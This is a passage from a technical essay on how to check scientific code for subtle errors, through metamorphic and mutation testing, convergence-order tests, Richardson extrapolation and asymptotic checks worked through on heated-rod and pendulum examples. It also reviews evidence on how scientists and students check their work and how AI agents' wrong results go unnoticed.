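| 63 × 63 | 188.66 |

The error should not grow as the grid gets finer. But the coarsest of the three grids gives a temperature between those from the two finer grids, so at least one of the finer grids must have a larger error, whatever the true temperature is. The faulty program failed this check at four of the nine points checked, although the errors there were only 0.2 to 0.7 percent.

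Special cases can sometimes detect such subtle errors, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they cannot. All four edges of a square affect its centre equally, so the exact temperature there is the average of the edge temperatures, here 190. Testing the centre of the finest grid against that value, with a tolerance of 0.5 percent, would have exposed the error. Metamorphic tests are most useful where no such value exists.

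Many wrong programs also satisfy a given relation. A post on a Fortran forum, *About "Metamorphic Testing" (property based tests)*, points out that a sine function that always returns zero still satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). Doubling the heat supplied to the rod should double its temperature everywhere, and it does even in the program without the u′ term. A relation is useful only if it fails for the mistakes the program is likely to contain.

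The relation being tested may also be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers often guess their relations, and argues that optimization is unusual because its theory supplies many proven ones. For example, if a program finds the cheapest delivery plan, relaxing a limit on the plan can never raise the lowest cost.

### Planting errors to test the tests

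A set of tests may pass because the program is correct or because the tests are weak. In mutation testing, the tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and counts how many fail at least one test. Wu and Mitchell's *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms* describes a tool that makes mutants automatically by deleting statements, reversing conditions, replacing constants and operators, or multiplying an assigned value by a constant.

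Suppose the tester plants four errors in the laser-pulse routine and runs four tests. The last test uses a pulse that should peak at 100 fs instead of at 0.

| Planted error | Energy over full grid | Peak and width of intensity | Field at every point | Peak of delayed pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift after the transform | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| No shift before the transform | missed | missed | caught | missed |
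| No division by the time step | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| Time runs backwards | missed | missed | missed | caught |

The energy test catches one error in four. Even the strict comparison of the field misses the time-reversal error, because a Gaussian pulse centred at zero is the same forward and backward in time. A tester who saw that mutant pass the first three tests would know to add an input that isn't symmetric about time zero, such as the delayed pulse.

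Some mutants pass every test because the change, such as dividing by a variable that always equals 1, has no effect. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) says studies should treat these "equivalent" mutants separately instead of counting every change as a real fault. Someone usually has to inspect the code to identify them.

For numerical programs, a test's result also depends on the tolerance. *Mutation Sensitivity Testing* (Hook and Kelly, 2009) found that a few well-designed tests could detect many faults, and that tightening the tolerance often helped more than adding tests. Wu and Mitchell point out that tighter tolerances need a more accurate oracle.

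The share of planted errors that the tests catch is a good guide to how well they catch real errors only if the two kinds of error are similar. Cameron (2013) states this assumption explicitly in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. Automatic mutants resemble typing mistakes, whereas many of the agents' errors described earlier were misunderstandings. Tests based on the same misunderstanding as the program may catch every mutant and still pass the wrong program.

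### Finding the faulty step

A failed test of a single routine leaves little code to search. If the anomaly appears only in the final result, the tester has to work backwards. The first step is to list the intermediate quantities and what theory says about each. A program for the laser pulse might have eight steps:

1. Read the spectrum from a file.
2. Convert wavelengths to frequencies.
3. Interpolate onto an even grid.
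4. Apply the chirp.
5. Transform to the time domain.
6. Square the field to get the intensity.
7. Cut out the time window for the figure.
8. Write the data.

Suppose the output is almost zero everywhere. The quickest way to find the first quantity that breaks its bound is to halve the list of steps repeatedly. After step 4, the spectrum has the right centre, width and energy, so the problem comes later. After step 6, the intensity peaks at −500 fs, so the problem is in step 5 or 6. After step 5, the field already peaks at −500 fs, so the error is in that step, the transform. Three checks are enough for eight steps, and ten would be enough for about a thousand.

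The search depends on good checks. If the tester had checked only the energy after step 6, the energy would have been correct, and the tester would have moved on to steps 7 and 8, which contain no error. Later code can also hide an error. In r.avaflow, a safeguard replaced the NaNs with zeros, so a search for NaNs after that point would have found none. The tester should check values before any step that clips, rescales or replaces them.

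After finding a suspected fault, the tester should change one thing at a time and rerun the program. The PRBench pulse had both a missing shift and a wrong chirp. If an agent corrected the chirp first, the plotted window would still be almost empty, and the agent might undo a correct repair. It can avoid this by checking the quantity that each change should affect, such as the pulse's width for the chirp and its peak position for the shift.

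Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never reasoned backwards from an anomaly in this way. When an agent or a person does find the faulty step, they can keep the input that exposed it as a permanent unit test, which will catch the same error if it returns when somebody rewrites the routine.

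## Testing convergence rates and asymptotic behaviour

Refining a grid tests how fast a program's results converge, and pushing a physical parameter towards an extreme tests the form they take in that limit. A wrong program is less likely to pass either test by luck than to match a single number. Theory can often predict the behaviour at the extremes even when nobody can solve the problem for values in between.

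### Order of accuracy

Once the grid spacing h is small enough, the error E of most methods shrinks as a power of h:

E(h) ≈ C·hᵖ.

The constant C depends on the problem, but the exponent p, the order of accuracy, depends mainly on the method. Halving the spacing gives E(h/2) ≈ C·hᵖ/2ᵖ, so the ratio of the two errors is about 2ᵖ, and

p ≈ log₂(E(h)/E(h/2)).

Halving the spacing therefore cuts the error by a factor of 4 for a second-order method and by a factor of 2 for a first-order method.

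A Taylor series gives the expected order. The standard formula for a second derivative, (u(x+h) − 2u(x) + u(x−h))/h², equals u″ plus an error of about h²·u⁗/12, so it is second order. The simplest formula for a slope at the end of a grid, (u(x) − u(x−h))/h, is off by about h·u″/2, so it is only first order.

Consider a rod of length 1 with constant conductivity. The left end stays at temperature zero and the right end is insulated, so the slope there must be zero. If the heat supplied at each point is (π²/4)·sin(πx/2), the exact temperature is sin(πx/2), which reaches 1 at the insulated end. Two programs solve this problem with the same second-order formula inside the rod. The correct one handles the insulated end by adding a mirror-image point beyond it. The faulty one sets the last two temperatures equal, which looks like a natural way to make the slope zero. They have these errors at the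 insulated end:

| Grid spacing | Error, correct program | Order | Error, faulty program | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00206 | | −0.1213 | |
| 0.05 | 0.000514 | 2.00 | −0.0612 | 0.99 |
| 0.025 | 0.000129 | 2.00 | −0.0307 | 0.99 |
| 0.0125 | 0.0000321 | 2.00 | −0.0154 | 1.00 |

The boundary line that sets the last two temperatures equal makes the whole program first-order accurate. It puts the zero slope half a grid cell before the end of the rod, so the program loses the heat supplied to that last half cell, and the temperature rises too slowly along the entire rod.

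The faulty program converges, and its error on the finest grid is 1.5 percent, which would be hard to see on a plot. Roy ranks four ways to judge a program, from weakest to strictest: an expert looks at the output, the error is small, the error shrinks on finer grids, and the error shrinks at the expected rate. He recommends the last as the acceptance test because it is the most sensitive to coding mistakes. On the finest grids, this program would clearly fail only that test.

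The test can still miss this bug if the exact solution is poorly chosen. If the tester had used sin(πx) as the exact temperature and fixed the slope at the right end at −π, as in one of the manufactured solutions described earlier, the same careless slope formula would have passed. Its first-order error is proportional to u″, which is zero for sin(πx) at x = 1. On a rod with constant conductivity, halving the spacing from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the error at that end from 0.0259 to 0.0065, which is second-order convergence.

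Roache contrasts order tests with reading the source code, which a person can do "interminably" without being able to claim verification. He argues that if grid tests show a program is second order, only strange coding could invalidate the result, such as a parameter limit that the tests never reached.

Order tests also work on large programs. Roy describes a test of two fluid-dynamics programs, Premo and Wind, that used a manufactured solution for supersonic flow and five grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both programs should be second order. As the grid got finer, Premo's observed order settled at 2. Wind's seemed to settle slightly above 2, though Roy thought an even finer grid would be needed to be sure.

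### When a correct program shows the wrong order

The formula for p assumes that one term dominates the error, but on coarse grids several terms may be similar in size. Suppose the error is 0.2h² + 0.002h, where the second term comes from a small boundary mistake. Between spacings of 0.1 and 0.05, the observed order is 1.87, which a tester might accept as nearly 2. Between 0.001 and 0.0005, it is 1.07. An order that keeps drifting as the grid gets finer is a reason to keep refining, whether it drifts towards the expected value or away from it, since a correct program can also start with the wrong order and settle to the right one on finer grids.

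Programs that simulate change over time have two step sizes, the grid spacing and the time step. Roy works through a simple scheme for heat flow that is second order in the grid spacing but first order in the time step. If the tester refines only the grid, the error stops shrinking once the time step accounts for most of it, and the observed order falls towards zero. Refining only the grid can also hide a mistake in the time-stepping code, because the output converges while the error from time-stepping stays the same. Yang imagines a similar case in which a simulation of a reactor part converges and produces smooth temperatures, but a badly chosen time step makes the stresses wrong by a factor of three.

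A correct program may also converge at a lower order than its method should achieve because of the problem it is solving. Roy cites work by Carpenter and Casper suggesting that simulations of frictionless flow with shock waves drop to first order on fine grids, whatever the order of the method. An agent that sees first-order convergence in such a simulation has not necessarily found a bug, so the tester should measure the order on a smooth problem first.

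The word "convergence" can cause confusion too, because it also describes an iterative solver approaching its solution on a fixed grid. Many programs stop when the answer barely changes between iterations. But if each iteration removes only 1 percent of the remaining error, a change of 0.000001 leaves an error of about 0.0001. Roy recommends checking the residual instead, which is the imbalance left after substituting the current answer into the equations on the grid. In his tests, the residual closely followed the true iterative error.

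### Richardson extrapolation

Without an exact solution, the tester cannot calculate E(h) directly, but two grids are enough to estimate it if the order is known. Let f(h) be some result of the program, such as the temperature at one point, and let f* be its unknown exact value. Then

f(h) ≈ f* + C·hᵖ and f(h/2) ≈ f* + C·hᵖ/2ᵖ.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives C, and putting C back gives

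f* ≈ f(h/2) + (f(h/2) − f(h))/(2ᵖ − 1).

Richardson extrapolation estimates the exact answer from results at two grid spacings. For a second-order method, when the spacing is halved, it subtracts the coarse result from the fine one, divides the difference by 3, and adds that to the fine result. The correct program for the insulated rod gives 1.002059 at the right end with a spacing of 0.1, and 1.000514 with 0.05. Extrapolating from these gives a value within a millionth of the exact answer, 1.

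A third grid lets the tester measure the order as well:

p ≈ log₂((f(h) − f(h/2))/(f(h/2) − f(h/4))).

The faulty program for the insulated rod gives 0.8787, 0.9388 and 0.9693 on the three coarsest grids. The successive differences are 0.0601 and 0.0305, so the observed order of convergence, p, is about 0.98. The tester can therefore detect the fault without knowing that the exact answer is 1.

If the tester uses only two grids and assumes second-order convergence, the error estimate can be badly wrong. With the first two values, the formula gives an error of 0.020 on the finer grid, but the true error is 0.061. Roache's grid convergence index, an error band based on the same formula, allows for this by multiplying the estimate by a safety factor. Roy gives a recommended factor of 3 for two grids, and 1.25 if three grids confirm the expected order. In this example, a factor of 3 gives 0.060,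 slightly less than the true error.

Reporting the difference between results on two grids as the error, as people sometimes do, can be misleading. In Roy's example, where two results differ by 5 percent, the estimated error is 0.71 percent for a third-order method with the spacing halved, but 9.1 percent for a first-order method with the spacing reduced by a factor of 1.5.

Richardson extrapolation can also show which parts of a simulation are reliable. Roy describes a simulation of air flowing over a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound. In the region of smooth flow, the estimated error in the surface heating reached 8 percent on the coarsest grid and about 0.5 percent on the finest. The estimates followed the expected second-order pattern along the cone, except where the flow abruptly became turbulent.

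### Convergence to the wrong answer

A comparison between grids shows that the program is approaching some answer at the right rate, but not that the answer solves the right equation. In the earlier example of a rod with varying conductivity, where the program leaves out the u′ term, the exact temperature at x = 1/4 is 0.7071.

| Grid spacing | Temperature at x = 1/4 | Change from previous grid | Error against exact solution |
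|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.6811 | | −0.026 |
| 1/8 | 0.6519 | −0.0292 | −0.055 |
| 1/16 | 0.6449 | −0.0071 | −0.062 |

The changes shrink by a factor of about 4.1, which gives an observed order of 2.05. Richardson extrapolation predicts a final value of 0.643 and an error of 0.002 on the finest grid. These figures are correct for the equation the program solves, but the true error is 0.062. The mistake is visible in the last column, where the error grows as the grid gets finer.

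An order test against a manufactured solution can therefore find a missing term, a wrong physical constant or a wrong unit, all of which a test that only compares grids will miss. An agent that reports "second-order convergence" may have done either test, so a reader should check what it compared the results with.

### Asymptotic checks

The reasoning used for grid spacing, an artificial parameter, also applies to physical parameters such as an angle, a temperature or the strength of a force. Theory often gives a simple formula for how a result behaves near a limit. For a small parameter ε, the result may differ from its limit by about A·ε^q. A result that grows without bound may have the form a·ln(1/δ) + b, where δ is the distance from the parameter value at which the result becomes infinite.

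These formulas contain several numbers to check. The exponent q determines the factor by which the deviation falls when ε halves, and the coefficient A determines the deviation's size. In the logarithmic formula, a is the slope on a plot against ln(1/δ), and b is a constant offset. A program can get one of these numbers right and another wrong, as in the pendulum example.

#### The period of a pendulum

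A pendulum of length L swings under gravity g after someone releases it from rest at an angle θ₀. For small swings its period is T₀ = 2π√(L/g), but larger swings take longer. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, derive the exact period from the conservation of energy, which gives the speed at each angle θ:

(dθ/dt)² = (2g/L)·(cos θ − cos θ₀).

A quarter of the period is the time the pendulum takes to fall from θ₀ to the lowest point. Adding up dθ divided by the speed gives

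T/4 = √(L/2g)·∫ dθ/√(cos θ − cos θ₀), from 0 to θ₀.

The quantity inside the integral becomes infinite at θ₀, where the pendulum is momentarily at rest. Lima and Arun remove the problem by changing the variable to φ, where sin φ = sin(θ/2)/sin(θ₀/2). The result is

T = 4√(L/g)·K(m), with m = sin²(θ₀/2),

where K(m) = ∫ dφ/√(1 − m·sin²φ), from 0 to π/2.

K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. It has no expression in elementary functions, so a program would normally call a library for it, but conventions for its argument differ. NIST's *Physical Applications*, part of a standard online reference on mathematical functions, gives the period (in units where L/g = 1) as 4K(sin(α/2)), where α is the starting angle and K takes the modulus k. The function ellipk in the Python library SciPy takes m = k² instead, and its documentation includes a warning to choose the correct parameter.

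An agent that copies the NIST formula into a SciPy program will therefore pass sin(θ₀/2) to a function that expects its square. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the program runs without an error message. For L = 1 m, g = 9.81 m/s² and θ₀ = 90°, the correct input is 0.5 and the period is 2.368 seconds. The program instead passes 0.707 and gives 2.664 seconds, which is 12.5 percent too long but still plausible. A unit test of ellipk would pass, since the library function is correct.

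#### Small swings

When m is small, K(m) ≈ (π/2)(1 + m/4). Since m is then about θ₀²/4, with the angle in radians, the period is

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16).

A pendulum released from a small angle θ₀ has a period of about T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), where T₀ is the period in the limit of zero amplitude. Lima and Arun credit this formula to Bernoulli in 1749. The exact period uses an elliptic integral with parameter m = sin²(θ₀/2). If the code passes sin(θ₀/2) instead, the result is about T₀(1 + θ₀/8). Both versions return T₀ when θ₀ is zero, so a test at that point can't distinguish them. Halving a small θ₀ should cut the deviation from T₀ by a factor of about 4, but with the bug it falls by a factor of about 2.

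Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, tabulates exact values of T/T₀ for angles from 15° to 90°. The first three ratios for the correct program follow from that table:

| Angle halved | Factor, correct program | Factor, program with bug |
|---|---|---|
| 90° to 45° | 4.51 | 2.64 |
| 60° to 30° | 4.20 | 2.37 |
| 30° to 15° | 4.05 | 2.16 |
| 15° to 7.5° | 4.01 | 2.08 |

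The coefficient needs its own check. Suppose the agent had passed the correct kind of parameter but forgotten to halve the angle, so that m = sin²θ₀. For angles up to 45°, the program would return the period of a pendulum with twice the amplitude. Halving the angle from 30° to 15° would still reduce the deviation by a factor of 4.20, so the exponent would look right. But dividing the deviation at 15° by θ₀² would give 0.254 instead of the theoretical value of about 1/16, or 0.0625.

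#### Swings close to 180°

A pendulum on a rigid rod can start almost upside down, where it takes a long time to begin falling. The period becomes infinite at 180°. If δ is the remaining angle in radians, π − θ₀, then 1 − m = sin²(δ/2), which is about δ²/4. Near m = 1, K(m) is approximately ½·ln(16/(1 − m)), so

K ≈ ln(8/δ) = ln(1/δ) + ln 8.

With the bug, 1 − m becomes 1 − cos(δ/2), or about δ²/8, which is half the correct value. Because K depends on the logarithm of this quantity, the factor of 2 only adds a constant:

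K ≈ ln(1/δ) + ln 8 + ½·ln 2.

The slope is still right, but K is too large by ½·ln 2, or 0.347. For this pendulum that makes the period 0.443 seconds too long, however close the starting angle is to 180°.

#### Which checks find the bug

| Check | Theory | Correct program | Program with bug | Bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period at θ₀ = 0 | 2.006 s | 2.006 s | 2.006 s | missed |
| Period never below T₀ between 0° and 180° | yes | yes | yes | missed |
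| Period grows with the angle | yes | yes | yes | missed |
| Deviation at 30° divided by deviation at 15° | about 4 | 4.05 | 2.16 | caught |
| Increase in period from 179° to 179.9° (slope) | 2.94 s | 2.94 s | 2.94 s | missed |
| K − ln(1/δ) at 179.9° (constant) | 2.079 | 2.079 | 2.426 | caught |

The bug passes the first three checks because sin(θ₀/2) and its square are both 0 at 0° and 1 at 180°, and both rise steadily in between. Carvalhaes and Suppes (2008), in *Approximations for the period of the simple pendulum*, note that K has its minimum of π/2 at zero and rises steadily to infinity. Any input that rises steadily from 0 to 1 will therefore give a period that starts at T₀, never falls below it and keeps growing. These checks would catch a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2 in front of K, but not a wrong power in its argument.

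The slope check passes for a different reason. A logarithm turns a constant factor into a constant offset, so the slope depends only on the power of δ in 1 − m. The check would catch some other bugs. For example, if a program used m = θ₀/π, 1 − m would be proportional to δ instead of δ², and the slope would be half the correct value.

If the effect of a likely mistake disappears in the limit, as it does here for small swings, the tester should measure how the program approaches that limit. The opposite mistake, passing the square of the modulus to a function that expects the modulus itself, would make the deviation fall by a factor of 16 instead of 4.

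Other simple checks also catch the bug. Releasing the pendulum from −90° should give the same period as releasing it from 90°. The faulty program passes a negative number to the library, which accepts it, and the program returns 1.747 seconds for −90° and 2.664 for 90°. An upper bound on the period also catches the bug. Gatland gives a series for T/T₀ whose partial sums are always too low, and an adjusted version that is always too high. At 90°, with terms up to the third power of m, they put T/T₀ between 1.172 and 1.185. The correct value is 1.180, but the faulty program gives 1.328, which is above the upper bound. Gatland suggests using such approximations to check students' programs for studying chaotic pendulums.

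Near 180°, MaRDI's *DLMF:19.9.E2*, an entry in a database of mathematical formulas, gives much tighter limits. K divided by ln(4/k′) lies between 1 + k′²/8 and 1 + k′²/4, where k′ = √(1 − m). At 179°, this puts K between 6.12774 and 6.12780, while the faulty program gives 6.474. The tester has to calculate k′ from the angle, as cos(θ₀/2), because a test that takes m from the faulty program will only confirm that SciPy evaluates K correctly.

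A second program can avoid the ambiguous convention by using Carvalhaes and Suppes's method. It starts with the numbers 1 and cos(θ₀/2), replaces them with their average and the square root of their product, and repeats until the two agree. The period is T₀ divided by the final number. At 90°, the pair goes from 1 and 0.70711 to 0.85355 and 0.84090, then to 0.84722 and 0.84720, and settles at 0.84721. With a T₀ of 2.006 seconds, the period is 2.368 seconds.

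### Where asymptotic checks mislead

The most common difficulty is that the parameter is not close enough to its limit. In the pendulum example, the correct program's factor is 4.51 when the angle goes from 90° to 45°, so a test that requires 4 within 10 percent would reject it. The slope near 180° is further off, since between 90° and 120° K rises only 75 percent as fast as the logarithmic formula predicts. The tester should therefore use several values and check whether the factor settles at the predicted number. For the correct program it goes from 4.51 to 4.20, 4.05 and 4.01, while for the faulty one it approaches 2.

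The theoretical formula may also converge slowly. Carvalhaes and Suppes report that for a pendulum with an amplitude of 179°, the usual power series for the period is off by more than 20 percent when truncated at order 500. A tester who used this truncated series as the reference would reject a correct program.

Going further towards the limit eventually makes the test less accurate because of rounding. The tester finds the deviation by subtracting 1 from T/T₀, which for small swings cancels nearly all the digits. At an angle of 10⁻⁷ radians, the true deviation is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, only about three times the gap between 1 and the next double-precision number. At 10⁻⁸ radians, the computer stores T/T₀ as exactly 1, so the computed deviation is zero. The halving test then divides zero by zero and returns NaN. Angles between about 1° and 30° are small enough for the theory to hold and large enough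 to avoid serious rounding error.

Rounding also makes the check unreliable near 180°. When δ is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ radians, double precision can't store sin(θ₀/2) accurately enough, and even the correct program returns a K that is about 0.30 too low, nearly as large an error as the bug causes. At 10⁻⁸ radians, m rounds to exactly 1 and the period becomes infinite instead of 26.2 seconds. For such cases SciPy provides the function ellipkm1, which takes 1 − m as its input. The program should calculate that input directly as sin²(δ/2), since subtracting m from 1 would bring the rounding error back.

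The grid or time step can also interfere. Many programs would find the pendulum's period by simulating its motion in small time steps. With 20 steps per swing, the common leapfrog method makes the period about 0.41 percent too short. At a starting angle of 15°, the true period is 0.43 percent longer than T₀, so the two nearly cancel and the angle appears to have no effect. The tester should first reduce the time step until the numerical error is much smaller than the deviation, then start halving the angle.

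## How scientists check their code in practice

Many scientists who write code test it only informally, and some have never learned how to do more. An AI agent that skips checks may therefore not be doing worse than the person it replaces. Evidence about human practice comes from surveys, a large comparison of commercial programs, well-documented mistakes and studies of students.

### Surveys of testing

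Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies from before January 2013. Only 12 of them applied any of the five standard kinds of software testing, such as unit tests of single routines, and 8 of the 12 applied just one. These figures count publications rather than scientists, and many of the studies were about other subjects, such as how scientists work with software engineers. Among the individual cases, climate modellers relied heavily on tests of the whole program and almost never tested single routines. One team that did test single routines found two faults that tests of the whole program could not reveal.

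The review also suggests that scientists tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, so they test whether the model is good and not whether the code has faults. Some scientists thought they needed new physics or a new algorithm, then discovered that the problem was a small coding mistake. Scientists did check their output against oracles, including second programs, analytic solutions, experiments and their own judgement, but Kanewala and Bieman found no empirical studies of how well these detect subtle faults in scientific software.

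People who write research software for a living test more. *Testing Research Software* (Eisty, Kanewala and Carver, 2025) surveyed 131 people, 82 percent of whom called themselves research software engineers. Although 114 of the 131 had never taken a formal course in testing, 116 said their project used unit tests. Nobody mentioned metamorphic testing. Of 129 respondents, 75 often or frequently had trouble working out what a test should return. One respondent wrote that "real physics problems don't have exact solutions", a difficulty that manufactured solutions get around.

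Of the 126 people who answered the question about tolerances, 79 reported trouble with them. They described 28 ways of dealing with it, of which 7 involved adjusting the tolerance and only 3 involved using a reference solution.

Scientists who program mainly to get their research done seem to test much less. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 of them, mostly at American universities. Of these, 191 knew none of four standard practices: version control, testing, code review and continuous integration (automatically building and testing a program whenever someone changes it). Among those who knew a given type of test, fewer than half used it regularly. Computer scientists followed such practices more than people in any other field, even after the analysis allowed for programming experience.

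*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 506 written accounts from the same survey. In each, a scientist described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. About 29 percent of these scientists used unit tests at least half the time, whereas 89 percent of Eisty's respondents said their project used them at all. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the questions were different and both groups were volunteers.

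The accounts mention these checks, among others:

| Check of the AI tool's code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Compared with a previous or known result | 7.5% |
| Ran unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Many of the tasks involved rearranging data or drawing a plot, and looking at the output may be enough to check such work. Only 59 accounts involved mathematical or scientific computing. Still, the researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported, and more experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners.

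The surveys may underestimate how much scientists check their code, because the questions are mostly about practices from the software industry. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues cite observations of experienced computational scientists who were very sceptical of their code but did nothing that a software engineer would call testing. A physicist who compares a program's output with a known limit might not count that as a unit test. None of these surveys included a direct question about how often people test special cases or measure an order of accuracy.

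### Fields with formal rules

Some fields have had written rules for decades. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998) defines verification and validation and sets out general procedures. According to Freitas (2010), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers has issued three statements of standards for reporting numerical uncertainty in its *Journal of Fluids Engineering*. Oberkampf and Trucano reviewed the methods in *Verification and validation in computational fluid dynamics* (2002) and stressed the importance of testing the software itself. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (2007), they wrote that such methods had fundamentally improved the credibility of simulations in fields such as nuclear reactor safety.

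These documents are good evidence of what experts in those fields expect, but weaker evidence of what everyone does. Roache's warning about unverified commercial programs applies to fluid dynamics too. A rule about numerical uncertainty covers only part of the problem, since whoever wrote the heated-rod program that lost a term could have reported a small uncertainty for a wrong answer.

In a survey by Eisty and colleagues, 10 of 11 respondents on engineering projects often or frequently had trouble working out the expected output, compared with 5 of 16 on computer science projects. Engineers may face harder problems or look more carefully for the right answer, but the samples are too small to tell. The survey also did not separate fluid dynamics from other engineering.

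### Nine seismic programs

In the early 1990s, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts measured how much professional scientific programs disagreed. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how nine software packages processed the same data from oil and gas exploration. Oil companies collect this kind of data by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes, which the software cleans up and turns into a picture of the rock. The companies that wrote the packages were competitors, so they had developed them separately.

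The comparison followed 14 steps with published mathematics. A 46-page document fixed their order and every setting, and the researchers compared the packages' outputs along the way. After the first step, which only read and reformatted the data, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent, apart from subtle errors in two of them. By the fourth step, they differed by around 8 percent. The difference reached 30 to 100 percent in the middle of the sequence, fell to about 20 percent after a step that compressed the data, and was around 100 percent at the end. Even differences of about 5 percent were visible to the eye.

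Hatton compared this with other sources of disagreement:

| Comparison | Significant figures that agreed |
|---|---|
| Single-precision arithmetic | 6 |
| One package on different computers and compilers | 4 |
| One package as its developers kept changing it | 1–2 |
| Independent packages | 1 |

Given the second row, rounding and hardware are unlikely to be the main cause. In many places the data had also shifted by one or two time samples, an easily recognised error that typically comes from starting to count an array at the wrong position. The researchers corrected these shifts before calculating the spread, so the figures do not include them.

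Several times, the researchers told a developer about a discrepancy. Each time, the developer found a fault, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. So faults caused some of the disagreement, but the researchers did not trace all of it this way. They also had no exact answer to compare with. If two programs differ by 20 percent, at least one must be off by 10 percent or more, but the comparison does not show which.

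All of the companies had written testing policies, some of which Hatton called exceptionally thorough. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) rated the seismic industry's quality standards above average, yet found that disagreement between the companies' results grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code. Geologists could reach different conclusions from the final pictures about where the oil was, and Hatton warned that a company might drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. The experiment is more than 30 years old and covers only one industry, so its figures do not give an error rate for scientific software today.

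### The protein structures that came out reversed

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of MsbA, a protein that carries lipids. His group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and measure the brightness of the resulting spots. The spots come in pairs. If the crystal contains suitable heavy atoms, the two spots in a pair differ slightly in brightness, and these differences help researchers distinguish the true structure from its mirror image.

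The group processed its measurements with a homemade program that swapped two columns of data. *An honest mistake*, a forum post that reproduces a *Science* news report, explains that the swap inverted the electron-density map, the three-dimensional picture the group used to work out the structure. The program gave no sign of the error. A mirror image preserves every distance within a molecule, so a check of the protein's size would have passed.

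The mistake went uncorrected for about five years. In September 2006, Swiss researchers published the structure of a similar protein in *Nature*. One of its helices pointed the opposite way from the one in Chang's structure, which cast serious doubt on his result. The blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* identifies one of the researchers as Kaspar Locher, who had once worked in the same laboratory as Chang. Chang investigated the discrepancy and found the swapped columns.

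*Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew three papers from *Science* on 22 December 2006. Two more papers, one in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also contained wrong structures. *Further retractions of papers published in the journal Science* (IPBiz, 2006) quotes a newspaper report that Chang was working to retract those as well. Results from several papers can seem to support each other even when, as here, they share a fault.

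Chang blamed about ten lines of code. In Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Chang says of the software, "I didn't question it then." Chang now checks it "all the time". A unit test could have caught the swapped columns by giving the program one pair of spots with brightnesses of 100 and 90 and checking which column each number ended up in. The group could also have run the program on data from a protein whose structure was already known.

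### Whether students check special cases

Physics teachers often recommend testing a formula on a special case, such as an angle of zero. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed 11 students on introductory university courses. None of them checked a special case in the interview, although six had homework instructions that suggested doing so. Lenz and Gire, in *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis*, add that one question was designed to encourage the check. When asked about the strategy afterwards, nine students did not remember it and two thought it sounded familiar.

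*Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics* (2019) compares homework that told students which special cases to analyse with homework that only asked them to make sense of their answer. More explicit instructions did get students to try special cases. The students chose various cases and gave various reasons for the results, but few went on to judge whether their answer was right.

*Student Application of Special-Case Analysis for Physics Sense-Making*, by Hahn, Emigh and colleagues, found that some of the reasoning in a mechanics class was comparable to that of experts. But students also defended the result of a special case by saying that their mathematics was correct, which is circular because the check is meant to test the mathematics.

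Eichenlaub, Hemingway and Redish concluded from a case study that students can quickly learn to use extreme cases productively (*Drawing physical insight from mathematics via extreme case reasoning*). All of these studies are about physics problems, not code, and the interviews and the case study can't show how common the behaviour is.

### A fair comparison for AI agents

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a result should hold an agent to expert norms, because a missing term does the same damage whoever left it out. To find out whether agents make science less reliable than before, we should instead compare them with average practice, a much lower standard for which nobody has a good figure. Hatton, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, notes that researchers have put much more effort into counting defects than into measuring how they affect a program's output.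 The surveys cover how people check their code, but not how often it still gives wrong answers.

Students are a poor baseline for what language models know. Most of the students interviewed did not recognise special-case analysis, whereas language models learn from large amounts of text, including explanations of such methods. The students are more relevant to whether advice changes behaviour, since six of them had received the advice and did not follow it.

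Matching average practice may also not be enough when an agent writes the code. A scientist who receives a finished program has fewer chances to notice something odd than one who spends weeks writing it. Researchers most often reported checking AI-written code by running it, which the agent has usually done already. If neither the agent nor the scientist does more than that, a silent failure may go unnoticed.

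## How often agents' wrong results pass unnoticed

Nobody has measured a general rate of silent failure for scientific code written by AI agents. Four studies from 2026 each cover part of the problem, and their figures differ widely. In one, for models that regularly produced working simulation inputs, 30 to 68 percent of those inputs described a different problem from the one requested. In another, the strongest agent solved all 28 fluid-dynamics tasks correctly. The models in the first study could not run their code, and most had reasoning switched off.

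### The right method but the wrong numbers

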